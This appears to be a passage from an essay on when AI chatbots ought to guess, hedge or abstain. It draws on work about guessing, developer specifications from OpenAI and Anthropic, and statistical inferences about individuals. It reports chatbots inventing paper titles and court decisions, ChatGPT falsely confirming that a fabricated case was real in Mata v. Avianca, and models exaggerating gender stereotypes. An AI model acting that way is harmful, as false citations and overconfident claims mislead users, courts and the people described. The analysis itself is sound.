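Horowitz's account identifies the best guess but doesn't settle whether anyone should say it aloud. She deliberately considers only the aim of choosing the true answer, and her guesser has to choose. A chatbot asked for a stranger's birthday doesn't have to name a date, and "I don't know" is a good reply.

### Accuracy against informativeness

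People who aren't forced to choose can also make their guesses more or less specific. Dorst and Mandelkern argue in *Good Guesses* (2021) that a good guess balances its chance of being true against how informative it is to the listener. Their main example is Latif, who has offers from four law schools. Based on earlier applicants' choices, the chance that he will choose Yale is 38%, Harvard 30%, Stanford 20% and NYU 12%.

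"Yale" is a natural guess, although it is probably wrong. "Yale or Harvard" is natural too. But "Yale, Stanford or NYU" sounds odd, even though its 70% chance of being true is slightly higher than the 68% for "Yale or Harvard". Dorst and Mandelkern explain this with a formula for the expected value of a guess:

value = P × J^Q

P is the probability that the guess is true, and Q is the share of possible answers that it rules out. J is at least 1 and represents how much the guesser values a specific answer. A false guess is worth nothing. These are the values for three settings of J:

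| Guess | P | Q | J = 2 | J = 5 | J = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale | 38% | 3/4 | 0.64 | 1.27 | 2.45 |
| Yale or Harvard | 68% | 1/2 | 0.96 | 1.52 | 2.36 |
| Yale, Harvard or Stanford | 88% | 1/4 | 1.05 | 1.32 | 1.64 |
| One of the four | 100% | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The best guess becomes more specific as J rises, and "Yale" becomes the best guess once J passes 10.25. "Yale, Stanford or NYU" is never best, because "Yale, Harvard or Stanford" rules out just as much and is more likely to be true.

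The last row works like an abstention, since it gives the listener no new information. A guess beats it when P is greater than 1/J^Q. For the woman with the unfamiliar surname, naming the likely country beats saying nothing once J is above about 1.25. The threshold is about 6.7 for naming the city and about 371 for naming a birthday. The formula therefore also separates educated guesses from near-random ones, though even a near-random guess beats abstaining for someone who values specific answers enough. It doesn't account for the harm an error might do. Dorst and Mandelkern treat practical stakes as a reason to speak or keep quiet, separate from the quality of the guess.

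They then propose that people in conversation should say their best guess. Their evidence is that people often make flat statements they aren't sure of, and nobody minds. For example, someone asked "Where's Latif going to go?" might answer "He'll end up at Yale" without being sure. They accept that a stricter rule might govern a special class of full assertions, but think much of ordinary talk falls outside that class.

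The flat statements quoted, about a primary election, a concert, next autumn's teaching and so on, all concern the future. Listeners know that nobody can be certain about such things, so they hear a prediction. But a birthplace is a settled fact that somebody could have looked up, and a listener will reasonably assume that the speaker did. The examples are therefore weak support for a chatbot that states its guesses about settled facts without hedging.

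The wording of a question can also make a guess look firmer than it is. "Yale" is the best single answer to "Where will Latif go?", but the best answer to "Will Latif go to Yale?" is no, since the chance is only 38%. *A puzzle about guessing and inquiry* (2024) argues that this pair of answers conflicts with the requirement that a rational person's guesses be consistent with each other. However the conflict is resolved, it suggests a test for unhedged answers. If a model names a city as someone's birthplace but would answer "probably not" when asked whether she was born there, the unhedged answer has misled the reader.

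### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI publishes a description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in the version of October 2025, ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst:

1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

Unlike a test that grades replies only as right, wrong or "I don't know", this ranking gives some credit for hedging a guess that turns out to be false. But a model can't follow a ranking without knowing how far apart the outcomes are. Suppose, for illustration, that they are worth 1, 0.8, 0, −0.4 and −3 points. Hedging then beats abstaining when

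0.8p > 0.4(1 − p)

which means p is above a third. A flat answer beats a hedged one only when p is above about 93%. With these values, the model should hedge the guess about the woman's country and abstain on her city and birthday. If a hedged error did no harm at all, it should offer a hedged guess about everything.

OpenAI suggests that a model say "I think" or "It might be" when it has a leading guess that could well be wrong, and "I don't know" when it has no leading guess. It also asks models to avoid percentages unless someone requests them. This keeps conversation natural, but it relies on hedging words, which models use inconsistently.

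The document's examples separate educated guesses from blind ones more clearly than its ranking does. When a user asks for the Giants' roster without saying which team they mean, the model may assume San Francisco if the context suggests the user is a fan. OpenAI counts the same answer as a violation when the model has no such context. Two other examples involve MD5 hashes, which are strings of 32 characters that a program computes from a piece of text. The hash of "hello" appears all over the web, so a model may recall it, and hedging it counts as a minor fault. The hash of "gremlin" doesn't, so the model should recommend a tool that computes it. Giving a wrong hash is a violation even if the model puts "I believe" in front of it, although stating it without a hedge is worse.

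OpenAI also objects to too much caution. If a user asks why one company wants to buy another, the model should report the published reasons and offer likely ones, marked as such. OpenAI considers it a violation to reply that it's all speculation.

OpenAI has since revised the document. In August, it added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026). In October, it reorganized the whole text and retired much of the detailed style guidance (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Honesty now includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty. Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice (*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026), but the exact ranking above comes from the 2025 version.

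Under the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude, the model should acknowledge uncertainty or ignorance when relevant and avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. It should also avoid creating false impressions by any means, including technically true statements.

The two documents would usually lead to the same reply, but they differ on lucky guesses. If a model guesses without hedging that *To Serve and Protect* debuted on KVOS-TV, its answer is correct and confident, which is the best outcome in OpenAI's ranking. Anthropic's standard treats that answer as a fault because the model conveyed more confidence than it had. OpenAI adds that models shouldn't avoid expressing uncertainty because of its ranking, so it presumably wouldn't defend the unhedged answer either. But a developer who rewarded models strictly by outcome would reinforce it.

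### Four cases

Whether a guess misleads depends partly on the situation:

| Guess | Did the user invite a guess? | Can the reader check it? | What does an error cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The date of an unsigned letter | Yes | In part, from the paper, the postmark or events it mentions | Usually little |
| A private person's nationality | Usually not | Only through records or by asking her | It falls mainly on her |
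| The title of a researcher's paper | No | Yes, in a minute or so | A wasted search, or a false reference |
| A legal citation | No | Yes, in a legal database | A penalty for the lawyer and harm to the client |

A developer can't change any of this, but can train a model to mark its guesses and give the basis for them.

### An unsigned letter

Someone who asks roughly when an old family letter was written wants an estimate. "Probably the 1890s" is honest even if the model would be wrong nearly half the time, but "1894" would be misleading, because prose style can't narrow the date to a single year. OpenAI has a similar rule for uncertain quantities. In its example, a model may say that "over 100" or "100 to 150" species of large animals died out in the last ice age, but not "127".

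The basis for the estimate is worth giving here even if the user doesn't ask. Suppose the model points to the spelling "to-day" and the formal closing. An archivist would know that people tend to keep the habits they learned at school, so an elderly writer could have written the same letter in 1915. Knowing the model's reasons, she can judge which way the estimate is likely to be wrong, which she couldn't do from a percentage alone.

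The guess can become misleading when somebody copies it. If the archivist's catalogue records "1890s" without the "probably", the next reader can't tell that the date came from a chatbot's impression of the prose. A date given with its reason is a little more likely to be copied in full.

### A stranger's nationality

Suppose a user gives the full name of a private person and asks for her nationality. The model's training data contained nothing about her, but her surname makes it 80% likely that she is Portuguese. The question sounds like a request for a fact, so the user hasn't invited a guess. A flat "She is Portuguese" would suggest that the model has information about her beyond her name.

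A better reply is that the model has no information about this person, but the surname is most common in Portugal. A genealogist could weigh that against what she already knows. A landlord who wants to screen out foreign applicants could use the same information, so careful wording alone doesn't make the guess harmless.

A model that always names the most likely country is also wrong about the same people every time, no matter who asks. The penalty in a scoring rule usually represents harm to the person who asked, but the woman being asked about isn't part of the conversation and can't correct the answer.

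### Group statistics and individuals

The argument for using the surname is that a well-supported generalization is evidence like any other. Doctors consider a patient's age and ancestry when they decide which diseases to test for, and insurers charge young drivers more. Someone who ignores a reliable pattern will make more mistakes, and some of those mistakes will hurt the people they meant to protect by ignoring it. On this view, people go wrong when they exaggerate a pattern or ignore better evidence about the individual. They should hold a belief as strongly as the evidence supports, so a pattern that holds 80% of the time should produce 80% confidence.

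Rima Basu and Renée Jorgensen Bolinger think this leaves something out. People in this debate often cite an incident from 1995. The historian John Hope Franklin, who was Black, was hosting a dinner at his club in Washington when a woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Most of the Black people in the building were staff, so her guess may have been likely to be right, but most people still think she wronged him.

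Basu argues that a belief about a person can wrong them, even if nobody acts on it and the statistics support it. In her view, people owe it to one another not to treat each other merely as objects of prediction. She concludes that a belief that could wrong someone in this way needs better evidence than an ordinary belief.

Bolinger's objection concerns acceptance, which means treating something as settled. A person can be highly confident that a stranger belongs to some category without ruling out the alternative. She argues that accepting the claim on demographic evidence alone is a mistake in reasoning if an error would be harmful enough that the evidence doesn't justify ignoring the possibility. The harm from such errors also accumulates for people who repeatedly face the same assumption.

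Bolinger's distinction applies well to language models. "Most people with this surname are Portuguese" gives a probability, while "She is Portuguese" states a fact. A defender of statistical evidence should also object to the second answer, because it turns 80% into certainty, so the two sides disagree mainly about the hedged one. Basu's argument counts against even a hedged guess if the guess reduces the woman to her name. That seems too strict for a surname's country of origin, which usually isn't insulting, but it is more convincing when the guess concerns somebody's religion, criminal record or immigration status. It's also unclear whether a program can wrong anyone by believing something, although the person who reads its answer can.

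The defence of generalizations only works if models apply well-supported ones in proportion, and there is some evidence that they don't. Sadi and colleagues gave their five models sentences with a blank, such as "After the shift, the nurse said ___ was tired." These are the pronouns that the models chose when they chose a gendered one:

| Occupation | "She" | "He" |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 117 | 1 |
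| Teacher | 32 | 28 |
| Doctor | 7 | 51 |
| Engineer | 1 | 73 |

Women make up nearly nine in ten registered nurses in the United States, so "she" is a good guess for a nurse. But a ratio of 117 to 1 is far more lopsided than the profession. A model that always picks the likelier option will turn a majority into near unanimity, just as it assigns everyone with a given surname to one country. That doesn't explain why the models split almost evenly on schoolteachers, most of whom are also women in the United States. The models seem to follow stereotypes more than employment statistics.

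The guess was also unnecessary, because the models could use "they" or no pronoun without losing anything, as they did in 74.2% of the completions. The rate of choosing "he" or "she" ranged from 1.2% for Gemma 4 31B to 61.3% for gpt-oss-120b, so developers can evidently train a model out of the habit, or at least out of showing it. OpenAI also has a rule for this case. A model helping someone prepare questions for a nurse should write "your nurse" rather than "her", to avoid an unnecessary assumption.

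People can also volunteer facts about themselves. When users introduced themselves as a patient, a physician or a researcher, the models' answers to the same medical questions averaged about 260 or 270 words, up from 188 without an introduction. In a separate set of safety questions, patients got a warning 99.2% of the time, compared with 90.8% for users who gave no identity. The models didn't significantly reduce their warnings for people who claimed to be experts, so they didn't rely on an unverified job title to decide whether a warning was needed. Inferring a user's needs from what she has chosen to reveal is easier to defend than inferring a stranger's nationality, because she offered the information and can immediately correct a wrong assumption.

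### A researcher's paper

A user who asks for the title of a paper by a named researcher wants the title of a real paper. The researcher's field makes some subjects much more likely than others, but it provides very little information about the exact words of the title. When OpenAI asked a chatbot for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, the chatbot gave three different wrong answers.

A made-up dissertation title combines an educated guess about the subject, which may well be right, with a near-random guess about the wording, which is almost certainly wrong. The exact wording makes the answer look like a memory. An honest reply would give only the likely subject, as in "I don't know the title, but his early work was on machine learning theory, so the dissertation is probably on that." This would help someone search without inventing anything.

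Marking the title as a guess is better than stating it as fact, but leaving it out is much better. The user can check a title in a minute, which limits the harm, but if she finds nothing, she may assume the paper is just obscure and keep looking. A wrong guess about who wrote a real, famous paper, like the one Claude attributed to Andrej Karpathy, is easier to catch because a search shows the true authors.

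This request does invite a guess when the user half remembers a paper and offers clues, for example by asking "Could it have been by Karpathy?" She wants candidates, so the model can answer with a list of real papers that fit, marked as possibilities.

### A legal citation

A legal citation has even less room for guessing. It typically gives the names of the parties, the volume and page of a published series, the court and the year, so that a judge can find the decision. A model can guess a plausible court and decade from the subject of the dispute, but it can't infer the page number. If the volume has a thousand pages, a model that had everything else right would still have about a one in a thousand chance of naming the right page.

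In June 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's lawsuit against an airline. The lawyers had filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented, and they stood by those decisions after the court questioned them. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had replied that it was. Models have improved greatly since then, but the incident shows why asking the same model to confirm its answer doesn't verify it.

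The lawyers could have found the problem with a short search, but an invented citation is still worse than an invented title, because a citation is meant to assure the court that a decision exists and that somebody has read it. Every detail adds to that impression, so a fabricated citation misleads by its form, before anyone considers whether the case supports the argument. A hedge does little to help, because the lawyer will copy the citation into a brief without the "I think". Even a reader who notices the hedge learns only to look the case up, which she should have done anyway.

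A model without access to a legal database should therefore treat a citation it doesn't clearly remember the way OpenAI wants it to treat the hash of "gremlin", and send the user to a tool that can supply the real one. It can still help with the search, for example by explaining which legal question matters, which courts have probably dealt with it, and what terms to look for. These are also educated guesses, but a lawyer can use them without putting a false statement before a judge.
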